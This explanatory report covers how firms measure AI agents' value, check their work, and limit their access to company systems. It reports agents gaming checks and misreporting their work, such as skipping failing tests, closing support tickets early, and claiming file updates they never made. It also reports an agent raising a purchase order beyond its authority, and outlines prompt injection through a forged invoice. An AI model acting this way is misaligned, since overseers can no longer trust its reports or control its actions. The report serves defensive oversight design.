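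People choose different tasks when they have an agent. The note uses "Cadillac tasks" for work that would take a person a long time but isn't worth much. In one small check, a staff member would not have done three and a half of eight pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time for all eight. Counting that time as saved is misleading, because the person would never have spent it.

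The wholesaler's project shows how large the error can be. It would take 300 hours by hand but takes 60 hours of staff time with an agent, a fivefold saving by METR's measure. After subtracting computing costs and expected losses, the project returns $15,500 for those 60 hours, or about $258 an hour. If the same staff could have earned the firm $100 an hour on other work, the project makes their time about 2.6 times as valuable. If merging the records were worth only $11,000, the time saving would still be fivefold, but the staff's time would be worth just 8% more than on other work.

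The note gives other reasons for caution:

- People use agents on the tasks where they expect them to help. If a researcher spends half the day on coding that is four times faster and the other half in meetings, the gain over the whole day is 2.5-fold.
- Staff are usually quicker at their own speciality than the generic engineer whose time the model estimates.
- In most of the 34 cases where METR had a person's estimate to compare, the model expected the work to take longer than the person did.

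The method may also miss some of the time people spend checking an agent's work. It counts only ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, so half an hour spent reading the agent's code without sending a message adds nothing to the total.

METR later asked people about speed and value separately. METR (2026) defines value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and explains that extra tasks can inflate measures of speed. According to METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The investment site Angels Den reports that the median change in speed was threefold, and that only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The gap between speed and value is plausible, but neither figure is reliable on its own. In an earlier METR trial described by Fortune, 16 experienced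 developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer. The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, but the developers' misjudgement is a better reason to distrust surveys about time.

For the same reason, the 27% share of work in Anthropic's survey can't be read as a share of value. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks, of which 27 are extra. If the 73 ordinary tasks are worth $1,000 each and the extra ones $200 each, the extra tasks contribute about 7% of the total value. If one of the extra tasks is instead worth $100,000, they contribute 59%. In both cases, the extra tasks are 27% of the total number. Even the value of the extra tasks overstates what the firm gained, because staff could have used the time for something else.

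### How to measure the value of revived projects

A study would need to follow projects, not just people or tasks. Many firms already list work they would like to do. Before any agent starts, managers could record why they shelved each project, what they think it is worth and what it would cost to do by hand. Recording this first matters because people who enjoyed building something, such as a dashboard, may later overestimate how much the firm needed it.

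The researchers could then choose half of the projects at random and give each one an agent and a limited amount of staff time. The other half would stay on the shelf unless the firm decided to do them anyway. Some of these would probably go ahead within a year, and the researchers could count them. Without this comparison, the researchers might credit agents with reviving projects that would have started a few months later without them.

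Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave randomly chosen developers an early coding assistant. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed about 26% more tasks. Random selection makes this better evidence than a survey, but the researchers counted tasks, which doesn't show whether shelved projects became feasible, and the assistant only suggested code.

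Repeating such a trial with agents has become harder. METR notes that having people work without AI now costs more. In another METR publication, from February 2026, developers said they attempted different tasks when they had agents, and METR warned that differences in time might not represent differences in value. Selecting projects at random avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to give up their agent for ordinary work. But staff might quietly use their agents on the projects meant to stay shelved, so the researchers would have to track this.

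For each project, the firm would record computing costs and all staff time, including time spent on failed attempts, review and later repairs. It would also have to record what other work staff put off. If the wholesaler postpones a stocktake to merge its customer records, it should include the cost of that delay.

How to measure the value of a finished project depends on what the project was for. The wholesaler could count returned deliveries and misdirected bills before and after the merge. For an internal tool, the firm could check how many people still use it after six months and what they would do without it. For a new market, it would look at profit after several quarters. The people who judge the results should not have proposed the project and, where possible, should not know whether an agent did the work.

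The study would have to be large. A few projects may hold most of the value, as in the example of the $100,000 task, so one firm's average could depend mainly on luck. Serious losses are also rare. If each project has a 5% risk of one, there is a 36% chance that a trial of 20 projects will include none, and agents will look cheaper than they are. With 100 projects, the chance falls below 1%. Several firms would probably have to pool their results and follow the projects for at least a year, since a tool that saves time in its first month may later break and need repair by someone who understands how it works.

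## Does agents' work get the checking it needs?

The wholesaler could revive its project because staff needed only 60 hours to explain the job and catch most of the bad merges. Other firms may need more. A job needs more checking when the agent makes more mistakes and corrects fewer of them itself. It may get less than it needs if people have too much to read or think that checking is someone else's job.

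### How errors build up over a long job

If each step of a job succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result, an agent completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would therefore complete a 20-step job about 82% of the time and a 50-step job about 60% of the time. To complete 95% of 50-step jobs, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

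This model breaks down when the agent corrects itself. The invoice agent might open the wrong purchase order, see that the supplier's name doesn't match, and search again. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, its chance of completing the job rises to

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

The table gives the results for a 50-step job at 99% reliability per step.

| Share of its errors the agent repairs | Jobs completed correctly |
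|---|---|
| None | About 60% |
| Half | 78% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% |

Self-correction makes a large difference, but it works only on errors that produce a visible sign. An agent can tell that something is wrong when a search returns nothing, but not when it finds a purchase order with the right supplier and amount from the wrong month. If the agent misunderstands the task at the start, every later step may look consistent with the misunderstanding. Self-correction also comes too late if the agent notices a mistake only after a same-day transfer.

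The simple model also spreads errors evenly, whereas real errors tend to cluster in difficult jobs. Suppose 1% of steps fail on average, but all the failures fall in the most difficult fifth of jobs, where 5% of steps fail. The agent then completes about 82% of all 50-step jobs but only 8% of the difficult ones. A firm needs less checking overall than the simple model implies if it can identify the difficult jobs beforehand. Otherwise, it has to check every job to find them.

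### What a time horizon measures

METR measures reliability by the length of the task rather than the number of steps. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given probability. METR uses more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a human expert takes.

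In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is a lower bound.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, fails in half its attempts at tasks of that length, a failure rate few accounts departments would accept. The table shows how much shorter tasks must be for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours to reach higher success rates. In one column, the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the work, as in the model of independent steps. The other column uses the same type of curve as METR, with a slope set so that the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length.

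| Required success rate | Longest task if the failure rate is constant | Longest task if the odds halve with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes |

These figures are only illustrative, since METR estimates the slope separately for each model. But under either assumption, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks involving two days' work is reliable enough to make unchecked payments only when the task is very short.

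The horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results depend more on the choice of analysis as models approach the limit of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's figure describes how long a person would need for the task, as Anthropic notes in its study of how people use its agents, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Readers tend to confuse this with how long the model runs.

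A finished task may also have depended on help, as more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks did. A firm that counted only completed tasks would miss that help and probably allow too little time for it on the next project.

### Which failures people notice

Success rates don't show what goes wrong when agents fail. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect or want. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts until they had 120 that described such a failure, sorted the failures into types, and used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed. They ended up with 23 types in seven groups. A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts.

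| Group | Share of reported failures | How it might look with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Reopens the same invoice for hours without making progress |
| Keeping to instructions and plans | 26.8% | Pays in full although its instructions say to query a short delivery |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports that it checked the delivery record when it did not |
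| Limits of its autonomy | 15.7% | Changes a supplier's details without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds certain about a doubtful match |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Sends one supplier another supplier's prices |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Marks queries as resolved in order to clear its queue |

These proportions don't show how often agents fail. People post about what annoyed or surprised them, the collection is skewed towards communities that discuss coding, and the classifier missed about a third of the failures when tested against human judgement. The researchers use the posts only to identify kinds of failure.

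To learn how common and how serious the failures are, they surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Participants first described a failure from memory, then read short scenarios for five of the 23 types and said whether they had experienced each one, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific failure from memory, and together they mentioned 14 types. When participants read the scenarios, each of the 23 types was recognised by at least one person. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A manager who asks staff what goes wrong with their agents may therefore get a short and misleading list.

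Participants generally expected the types of failure they judged most serious to be the hardest to notice. Across the 23 types, the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. Serious failures that were hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done. In one post, an agent said it had updated fifteen files, but the user later found that one had not changed.

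Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and they rated how noticeable it seemed, not whether they could detect it in a test. People also can't report failures they never noticed, so the least visible ones are probably missing from the posts and underreported in the survey, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. A clerk who relies on the agent's own summary would miss the cases in which the summary is false.

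When participants described what they would change after a failure, the most common answer was new instructions (36%). People who had experienced the failure were more likely to suggest better instructions and more checking by hand, while people who had only imagined it were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Instructions are easy to add, but 13% of the failures reported on Reddit were cases of an agent ignoring an explicit one. Mittal and colleagues would prefer the software to supply evidence of what happened, such as screenshots, because the agent's account may be wrong and few people have the patience to read a raw log.

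### An experiment with flawed documents

Wiles and colleagues tested how well managers check drafts, and whether what the firm calls the drafter affects their checking. The survey that produced the 23% figure for agents on organisation charts covered managers in human resources and finance, 31% of whom said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate. Large companies are more likely to list agents on their charts. Managers at organisations that list them were slightly more likely to say they review AI-generated content thoroughly (66%, compared with 59% of other managers).

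About a week later, 857 of the 1,261 managers took part in the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets and the others reviewed job descriptions. The researchers told one group that the drafts came from an AI tool, another that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the managers, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were otherwise the same across the three groups.

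The main measure of accuracy combines two rates. Precision (P) is the share of a manager's flags that point to real errors, and recall (R) is the share of the errors that the manager flags. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so a manager who flags everything scores badly, as does one who flags a single obvious mistake.

Across the whole sample, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Managers missed most of the errors whatever the label. Those who thought they were checking an AI tool's drafts caught about 41% of the errors, and about 30% of their flags were wrong. The managers had little time to check the drafts, but many people who approve drafts at work are also short of time.

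The label did make a difference among managers whose organisations already list agents on their charts.

| Outcome in these organisations | With the AI tool label | Change with the AI employee label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (F1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for a second reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
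| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

Most reports of the study quote the 16% fall in accuracy. The share of errors caught fell slightly more, by about 19%. The researchers use the shift in accountability as evidence for the accountability wedge.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

An effect that appears only in a subgroup needs more scrutiny than one in the whole sample, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will find an effect by chance. The draft doesn't state how many managers were in this subgroup. If the subgroup's share was still 23% in the experiment, it contained about 190 managers, or about 60 for each label.

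The best test is whether the label's effect in these organisations differs from its effect elsewhere. For accuracy, the difference is −0.084 (standard error 0.039), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to −0.01, so the true difference could be about twice the estimate or close to zero. The evidence of a difference is stronger for second reviewers, at 25 points with an interval from about 8 to 42. The differences for accountability are statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

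This comparison would be stronger evidence if Wiles and colleagues had planned it in advance, but their detailed analysis plan is not public. The study's entry in a public trial registry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and escalation among the main outcomes. The researchers give a theoretical reason for expecting the effect where a firm has made the idea of an AI employee official. They also split the sample by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these splits reproduced the pattern. They report no such test for seniority, although middle managers made up 43% of respondents from organisations with agents on their charts and 30% of the others.

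The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. Managers might sensibly check less after six months without any reported trouble. But this can't easily explain the whole result, because the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in the subgroup did not check his drafts less carefully than the tool's.

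The March 2026 draft is preliminary. It dates the fieldwork to January 2025, but the registry lists the experiment as running from 9 to 16 January 2026, so the draft's year looks like a mistake. HCAMag describes a version published in July 2026 with the same 16% and 23%, which suggests that the main figures did not change in revision.

Some summaries overstate the experiment's findings. Kropp and colleagues, several of whom ran the study, write in their public summary that humanising AI can reduce the quality of review, but don't mention that the effect appeared only in some organisations. HCAMag writes that managers checked most carefully when they thought a person had done the work, and so does Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*. But in the whole sample, accuracy scores were practically identical whether the work was attributed to a human employee or an AI tool.

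Wiles interprets the requests for a second reviewer as avoiding responsibility, and told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road". This may be too harsh. The researchers rewarded managers for making a request if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them if they had caught more. Most had caught fewer than half, so asking for help was usually the right decision. In the subgroup, the AI employee label also made managers' requests better match their performance.

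The extra reviews could make up for the lost accuracy. Suppose a second reviewer finds 37% of the remaining errors. With the tool label, the first manager catches 37 errors in 100 and asks for a second review half the time, so together they catch about 49. With the employee label, the first manager catches only 30 but asks for a second review 72% of the time, and the total is still about 49. The firm gets the same quality but needs 22 more second reviews for every 100 drafts. If the second reviewer is also less careful because the draft came from an "AI employee" and finds only 30% of the remaining errors, the total falls to about 45.

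When managers gave up nothing by asking for a second review, almost all of them asked for one, including 98% of those in the tool group whose organisations had no agents on their charts. If staff in an office give up nothing by escalating work, nearly all of it may go to a second person who is as short of time as the first.

### Approving and interrupting

A reviewer of finished documents has them all in one place, but coding agents also ask for permission during the work, before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

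The 97% approval rate is poor evidence of how carefully users check requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. If it asked for permission every two minutes, a user would see 600 requests a week and refuse 18. If ten of the 600 were dangerous, the 18 refusals might include all ten or none, and the approval rate would be the same. To find out whether people are paying attention, a firm would have to plant bad requests and count how many its staff refuse, much as Wiles and colleagues did with documents.

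Anthropic's study of agent autonomy shows that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, the use of automatic approval rose from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. Yet the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* explains that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks unusual.

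Watching the whole job can be a good use of attention, since a person who does so may understand it better than one who approves it command by command. But it depends on problems being visible. An experienced user will probably interrupt an agent that keeps repeating itself, but may not interrupt one that reports a check it never made. According to the copy in The Greek Courier, Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people who switched to watching were only adjusting it to the way they preferred to work.

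The median turn, the time Claude Code worked before it stopped, was about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person can follow most of what happens in 45 seconds, but the few long turns may contain a disproportionate share of the work that nobody watches.

Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which the agent can proceed without asking each time, the default on several of its plans. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That is plausible, but manual review is an easy standard to beat if users approve nearly everything out of habit. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because longer unattended runs make its product more useful to customers. The company also says that auto mode users at business customers merge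 about 25% more code changes, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the changes were faulty.

### Why a better agent may get less checking

People also stop checking for reasons other than fatigue. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a perfectly rational worker who has to put in the effort of checking, while the employer judges the worker by results. In the model, arbitrarily small differences in how well people can check lead to very different behaviour. Some workers may delegate too much and check too little even as the AI gets better at the task.

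A simplified version with the invoice agent shows how this can happen. Suppose a check takes the clerk four minutes, and catching an error saves the clerk an hour later. The agent gets 10% of invoices wrong, and the clerk catches a share q of the errors in the invoices they check. A check then saves an expected 0.1 × q × 60 = 6q minutes, which is more than the four minutes it takes only if q is above two-thirds. A clerk who would catch 70% of errors therefore checks every invoice, while one who would catch 60% checks none.

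If the vendor improves the agent so that it gets only 5% of invoices wrong, a check saves at most 3q minutes. That is always less than four, so neither clerk checks anything.

| | Errors in 1,000 invoices | Escape the better checker | Escape the weaker checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a 10% error rate | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Agent with a 5% error rate | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The firm with the better checker has more uncaught errors after the improvement than before. Checking would still have been worthwhile for the firm. If an uncaught error costs the firm £200 and the clerk's time costs £30 an hour, each four-minute check costs £2 and prevents an expected loss of £7. The clerk skips the check because most of that £7 saving goes to the firm.

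Naming the clerk as the responsible person helps only if it changes this calculation. The firm could make checks quicker, for example by showing the invoice, order and delivery record side by side, or reward clerks for finding planted errors. Cutting the check from four minutes to two would lead the better checker to start checking again, since 3 × 0.7 is 2.1, just over two.

### Five agents and one reviewer

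The shortage of checking gets worse when one person supervises several agents. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number depends on how much the agents produce and how long each piece takes to check.

Suppose one accountant supervises five agents that each reconcile twelve supplier accounts a day, producing 60 outputs in total. A proper review takes 20 minutes, so the accountant can do 18 in the six hours available. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, a random selection of 18 will contain, on average, 1.8 of the six wrong ones. If the accountant catches half of the errors they see, an average of 0.9 will be caught and 5.1 will go undetected.

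In general, if a person reviews a share s of the outputs and catches a share d of the errors in them, the share of errors that escape is

1 − sd

which here is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. Catching half is not a pessimistic assumption, given that the managers in the experiment caught about 41%, though they had much less time for each document.

The formula also implies a limit on what the firm can gain from more reviewers. With three more accountants, the firm could review everything, but half the errors would still escape. To do better, it has to improve d, for example with clearer evidence or an easier format. The accountant could instead spend six minutes on each of the 60 outputs. This would catch more errors than the 18 full reviews if a quick look found over 15% of the errors. A quick look is probably better for errors that are obvious once someone opens the file, but a subtle error needs the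 full 20 minutes.

The accountant could also supervise fewer agents. Eighteen reviews a day cover the work of one and a half agents, so a firm that insisted on full review would have to leave the other three and a half idle. Much of the advice about human oversight involves this trade-off between checking all the work and using all the agents, and firms that promise to keep a person in the loop seldom say which they have chosen.

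### Sampling, automated tests and reviewing agents

Random sampling can measure an error rate with little work, but reviewers who miss errors make the rate look too low, as with the 300 clean invoices. The accountant finds an average of 0.9 wrong outputs in 18, an apparent rate of 5% instead of 10%. If the firm plants known errors and learns that the accountant catches half of them, it can correct the apparent rate by doubling it. A single day's sample is also very noisy. On a day with six wrong outputs, there is about a 37% chance that the accountant finds none of them. The firm should therefore add up the results over several weeks before it draws any conclusion.

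Automated tests can check every output where the right answer is clear. For instance, they can confirm that each payment in a reconciliation appears on the bank statement. They don't get tired, and they can catch an agent that falsely claims to have made a comparison.

The agent must also be unable to alter or get around the tests. One user in the study by Mittal and colleagues asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. In another case, a firm scored an agent on how fast it resolved customer support tickets, and the agent marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. A test that the agent can pass without doing the work gives the reviewer false confidence, which may be worse than having no test.

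A firm could instead have a second agent check the first. This agent can read all 60 outputs and handle questions that are too open for a fixed test. It would mainly help the accountant decide which outputs to review. Suppose it flags three of the six wrong outputs and, by mistake, six of the 54 correct ones. The accountant reviews these nine and another nine chosen at random from the rest. The table compares this with random review alone and with an automated test that catches three of the six errors before the accountant starts. The figures are assumptions, and a firm would have to measure its own.

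| Arrangement | Wrong outputs caught, out of six | Wrong outputs that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant reviews 18 at random | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Automated test first, then 18 at random | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Second agent flags nine, accountant reviews them and nine others | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| The same, but the flags come with evidence and the accountant catches 90% of flagged errors | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The second agent doubles the number of errors caught, but most errors still get through unless its flags help the accountant see what is wrong. A flag such as "payment 14 is missing from the bank statement" takes a minute to confirm, while "this reconciliation looks doubtful" leaves the accountant to redo the whole check. The automated test does better in this example because its decision takes effect without a person, which is appropriate only where the right answer is beyond dispute.

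Adding more reviewing agents gives diminishing returns when they share a weakness. Suppose 40% of errors come from something all the models misunderstand, such as an unwritten custom about short deliveries, and each reviewing agent independently catches 90% of the other errors. One reviewing agent lets 46% of all errors through, two let through 40.6%, and adding more can never bring the figure below 40%. This is why DeBardeleben wants the reviewer to have a different task or different information, and why a person who knows the supplier may still catch errors that several agents have missed.

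Reviewing agents can fail in the same ways as the agents they check. Mittal and colleagues found reports of agents that rated their own work too favourably, and of agents that asked for permission when they should have gone ahead. A reviewing agent with the second fault would flag 40 outputs a day instead of nine, and the accountant would soon clear the flags without reading them. A firm that uses a reviewing agent should therefore plant known errors among the outputs the agent reviews, as it would for a clerk, and count both the errors the agent misses and the correct work it flags.

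## Can agents be given access to company systems safely?

Even the best arrangements for checking the accountant's 60 reconciliations let two or three of the six wrong ones through. The damage such errors can do depends on what the agent can do in the company's systems. A firm can't give an agent access without any risk, but it can limit the damage to an amount it chooses beforehand.

### Three ways access goes wrong

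The agent may simply make a mistake. For example, the invoice agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and cancels the wrong payment.

An outsider may mislead an agent. For example, a fraudster might send a forged invoice containing text that the agent treats as an instruction to send the payment to a new bank account.

An agent may also exceed its authority while pursuing its task. Suppose a manager tells it to clear every invoice by the end of the month, and one invoice is £300 above its purchase order. The agent raises the purchase order by £300 and approves the invoice. It was not authorised to change the order, and it did so without being tricked or making an arithmetic error.

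A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it may be more likely to exceed its authority, because it can find more ways to finish a job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. This model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, calls all three problems "excessive agency". Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to a damaging action, whatever caused that output. It gives three root causes.

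| Root cause | OWASP's example | How it might look with the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | A tool for reading documents can also change and delete them | The tool for looking up suppliers can also edit their details |
| Excessive permissions | A tool that only reads a database uses an account that can also delete records | The agent logs in to the payment system as a senior clerk |
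| Excessive autonomy | A program deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation | The agent makes same-day transfers that no clerk has approved |

A firm that limits what an agent can do doesn't have to predict everything that might lead the agent to misuse its access. If the agent can't edit bank details, it can't change them by mistake, in response to a forged invoice, or to clear its queue.

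### Why a written instruction is not a barrier

An instruction such as "never change bank details" reaches the model as text, along with the invoice, earlier tool results and everything else it is working from. Training makes the model likely to follow the instruction, but nothing guarantees it. On a long job, the instruction may be many thousands of words back, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

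Instructions can also conflict. In one internal test, OpenAI told its model to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark, and it instead followed the benchmark's instructions for participants, which were to submit results on GitHub.

The payment system, not the model, enforces limits on what the agent's login may do. If the agent tries to change bank details without permission, the system checks the login's permissions and refuses, no matter how convincing the forged invoice was or why the agent made the request. OWASP therefore advises firms to have the connected systems check every request and decide whether to allow it.

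An agent may also get around its permissions if the software that enforces them has a flaw, or if someone has left another login where the agent can find it. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit such weaknesses to gain more. A firm that narrows its agent's access should also remove old passwords and unused accounts.

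A permission does not control how well an agent uses its access. For example, an agent allowed to pay known suppliers up to £500 can still pay the wrong one.

### An identity of its own

The quickest way to connect an agent is to lend it an employee's login. NIST reports that this has become common, as has running an agent on an employee's computer under that employee's account. Either way, the agent can do whatever the employee can do, and the system records its actions as the employee's. If an invoice agent using a senior clerk's login changes a supplier's bank details, the payment system logs the change under the clerk's name, even if the clerk had no part in it. The firm also can't shut the agent out without shutting out the clerk.

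NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of whoever operates it. If a clerk's agent made a change, the log would then show that the agent made it on the clerk's behalf. A separate identity also lets the firm set different limits for the agent and the clerk, and withdraw the agent's access without affecting anyone else's. It doesn't limit the agent by itself, since the firm could give the agent's account all of the clerk's permissions.

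### Least privilege when the steps vary

The invoice agent needs to read invoices, purchase orders and delivery records, and to write to the queue of draft approvals. If it is also allowed to schedule payments, the firm can give it a tool that accepts only an invoice number and an amount and always pays the account already on file, so the agent can't use it to send money to any other account.

OWASP prefers narrow tools to open-ended ones. A developer could let an agent save files by allowing it to run any command on the computer, but a tool that only writes files would allow far less harm. The login the tool uses should also have limited access. In another of OWASP's examples, an agent that recommends products only needs permission to read the database's product table.

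Giving an agent access safely is harder when nobody knows in advance what it will need. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions may not be fully predictable. A programmer can't list every record an agent will need, as they could for fixed automation.

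The accounts department could begin by giving the agent only the access that the department's last few hundred invoices required. If the agent needs more access to finish a job, it could ask a clerk to grant it for that job only. If the agent requests the same access every day, the firm should decide whether to make it permanent, because otherwise the clerk will soon start approving the requests without checking them.

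Booth and colleagues also consider agents that combine data from several sources. For example, each buyer in a firm might be allowed to see only their own suppliers' prices. If the agent can see all the prices and summarise them for any buyer, it may reveal something that none of them was supposed to know. A firm can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to records that the person asking could open.

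### Credentials that expire

A program presents a credential to prove that it may use a system, much as a person uses a password. Developers often give an agent a long-lived key because that is the fastest way to get a trial working. NIST points out that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

The firm could instead issue a credential that lets the invoice agent read one supplier's records for 15 minutes. A copy found in a log the next day would no longer work. Standards for short-lived, narrow credentials already exist, according to NIST, and some also tie a credential to the program that received it, which makes a stolen copy hard to use. But the agent could still misuse the credential during those 15 minutes. The service that issues credentials also has to refuse unsuitable requests, or the agent could ask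 for another.

A credential can record an act of delegation as well. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, describe a trading agent whose owner, Alice, authorises it to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Alice issues a signed digital credential that names her, the agent, the permission and the two dates. The system carries out a trade only if four conditions hold:

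- It has a record of Alice as the agent's owner.
- Alice has delegated this permission to the agent.
- The current time falls between the two dates.
- Nobody has revoked the delegation.

The agent loses the permission after 30 days unless Alice renews it. This default is sensible because if Alice forgets about the agent, it stops trading instead of keeping its access indefinitely.

Alice may also need to stop the agent sooner. In the example, a revocation takes about four minutes to become final, so a bad trade could go through before then. Ramil and colleagues therefore make trades above $10,000 wait for about 13 minutes. If the agent submits a $50,000 trade and Alice revokes its permission a minute later, the revocation becomes final eight minutes before the trade could take place. A weekly payment run gives an accounts department similar protection, with days instead of minutes to cancel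 a payment.

The $50,000 limit applies to each trade, just as the £500 limit applies to each payment, so Alice would also have to limit the total. Ramil and colleagues offer proofs and a worked example, but do not report results from a working business. They designed the system for financial markets that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no central operator. A firm that controls its own payment system can apply the same four checks without a blockchain.

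### Test data, approvals and logs

Staff need somewhere to test a new prompt or model where mistakes do no harm. The accounts department, for example, could copy its supplier file, replace the real bank accounts with invented ones, and have the agent process archived invoices using the copy. The test agent's credential should work only on the copy. If it also works on the live file, one wrong setting could let a test change real records.

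A person should approve each irreversible action, such as a same-day transfer, before it takes effect. OWASP suggests putting this step in the connected system or in the tool itself, so that it doesn't depend on the model to trigger it. The payment system would hold the transfer until a clerk confirms it. It should show the clerk the amount and account it will actually use, because the agent's summary may be wrong.

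Asking people for approval too often leads to approval fatigue, so NIST points to a remedy under development, a "flight plan" that a person approves before the agent starts. A clerk might carefully review and approve one plan to pay 40 named invoices, worth £18,200 in total, to accounts already on file, rather than rush through 40 separate approvals. The payment system would then block anything outside the plan.

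NIST also points out that an agent can ask the user for information during a task, including passwords. Staff should never give an agent their password, because it could then act as that employee and the firm would lose the benefit of giving it a separate identity.

OWASP recommends logs and speed limits because they limit the damage from a bad action, though they don't prevent it. The firm should keep the payment system's own log as well as the agent's, and the agent should have no permission to edit either. A speed limit gives people more time to notice a problem. Suppose the agent starts changing 20 supplier records a minute, and staff take 15 minutes to notice and five to cut off its access. They then have 400 records to repair. With a limit of two changes a minute, they would have 40.

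### A tested way to stop and undo

Closing the invoice agent's window may not stop everything it has started. Payments may remain scheduled, and another agent may still be working on a task the invoice agent gave it. To stop the invoice agent properly, staff would have to revoke its credentials, cancel pending payments and trace any work it had passed to other agents.

To undo the agent's changes, the company would need a recent copy of the supplier file that the agent has no permission to alter or delete. It would also need to know which later changes were genuine, because restoring yesterday's file would erase the corrections that clerks made this morning. The payment system's log helps identify those genuine changes.

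The department should practise recovery on test data. People may not discover that a backup is incomplete, or that the only colleague who knows how to restore it is away, until they try to use it. A drill also shows how long recovery takes, which the firm needs to know before it decides how fast the agent may work. Practice won't help the firm take back an email that has reached a supplier or a transfer that has cleared, so the agent needs approval before sending either.

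### Prompt injection and why there is no complete fix

An attacker can use prompt injection without a login by placing an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an invoice that anyone could email. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist such attacks, attributes the problem to confusion between the prompt, which should control the agent, and the data, which should not.

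Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. For example, a well-written database program labels each part of a request as one or the other, and the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the document it is processing, such as an invoice, as one sequence of text, and has to work out which parts to obey.

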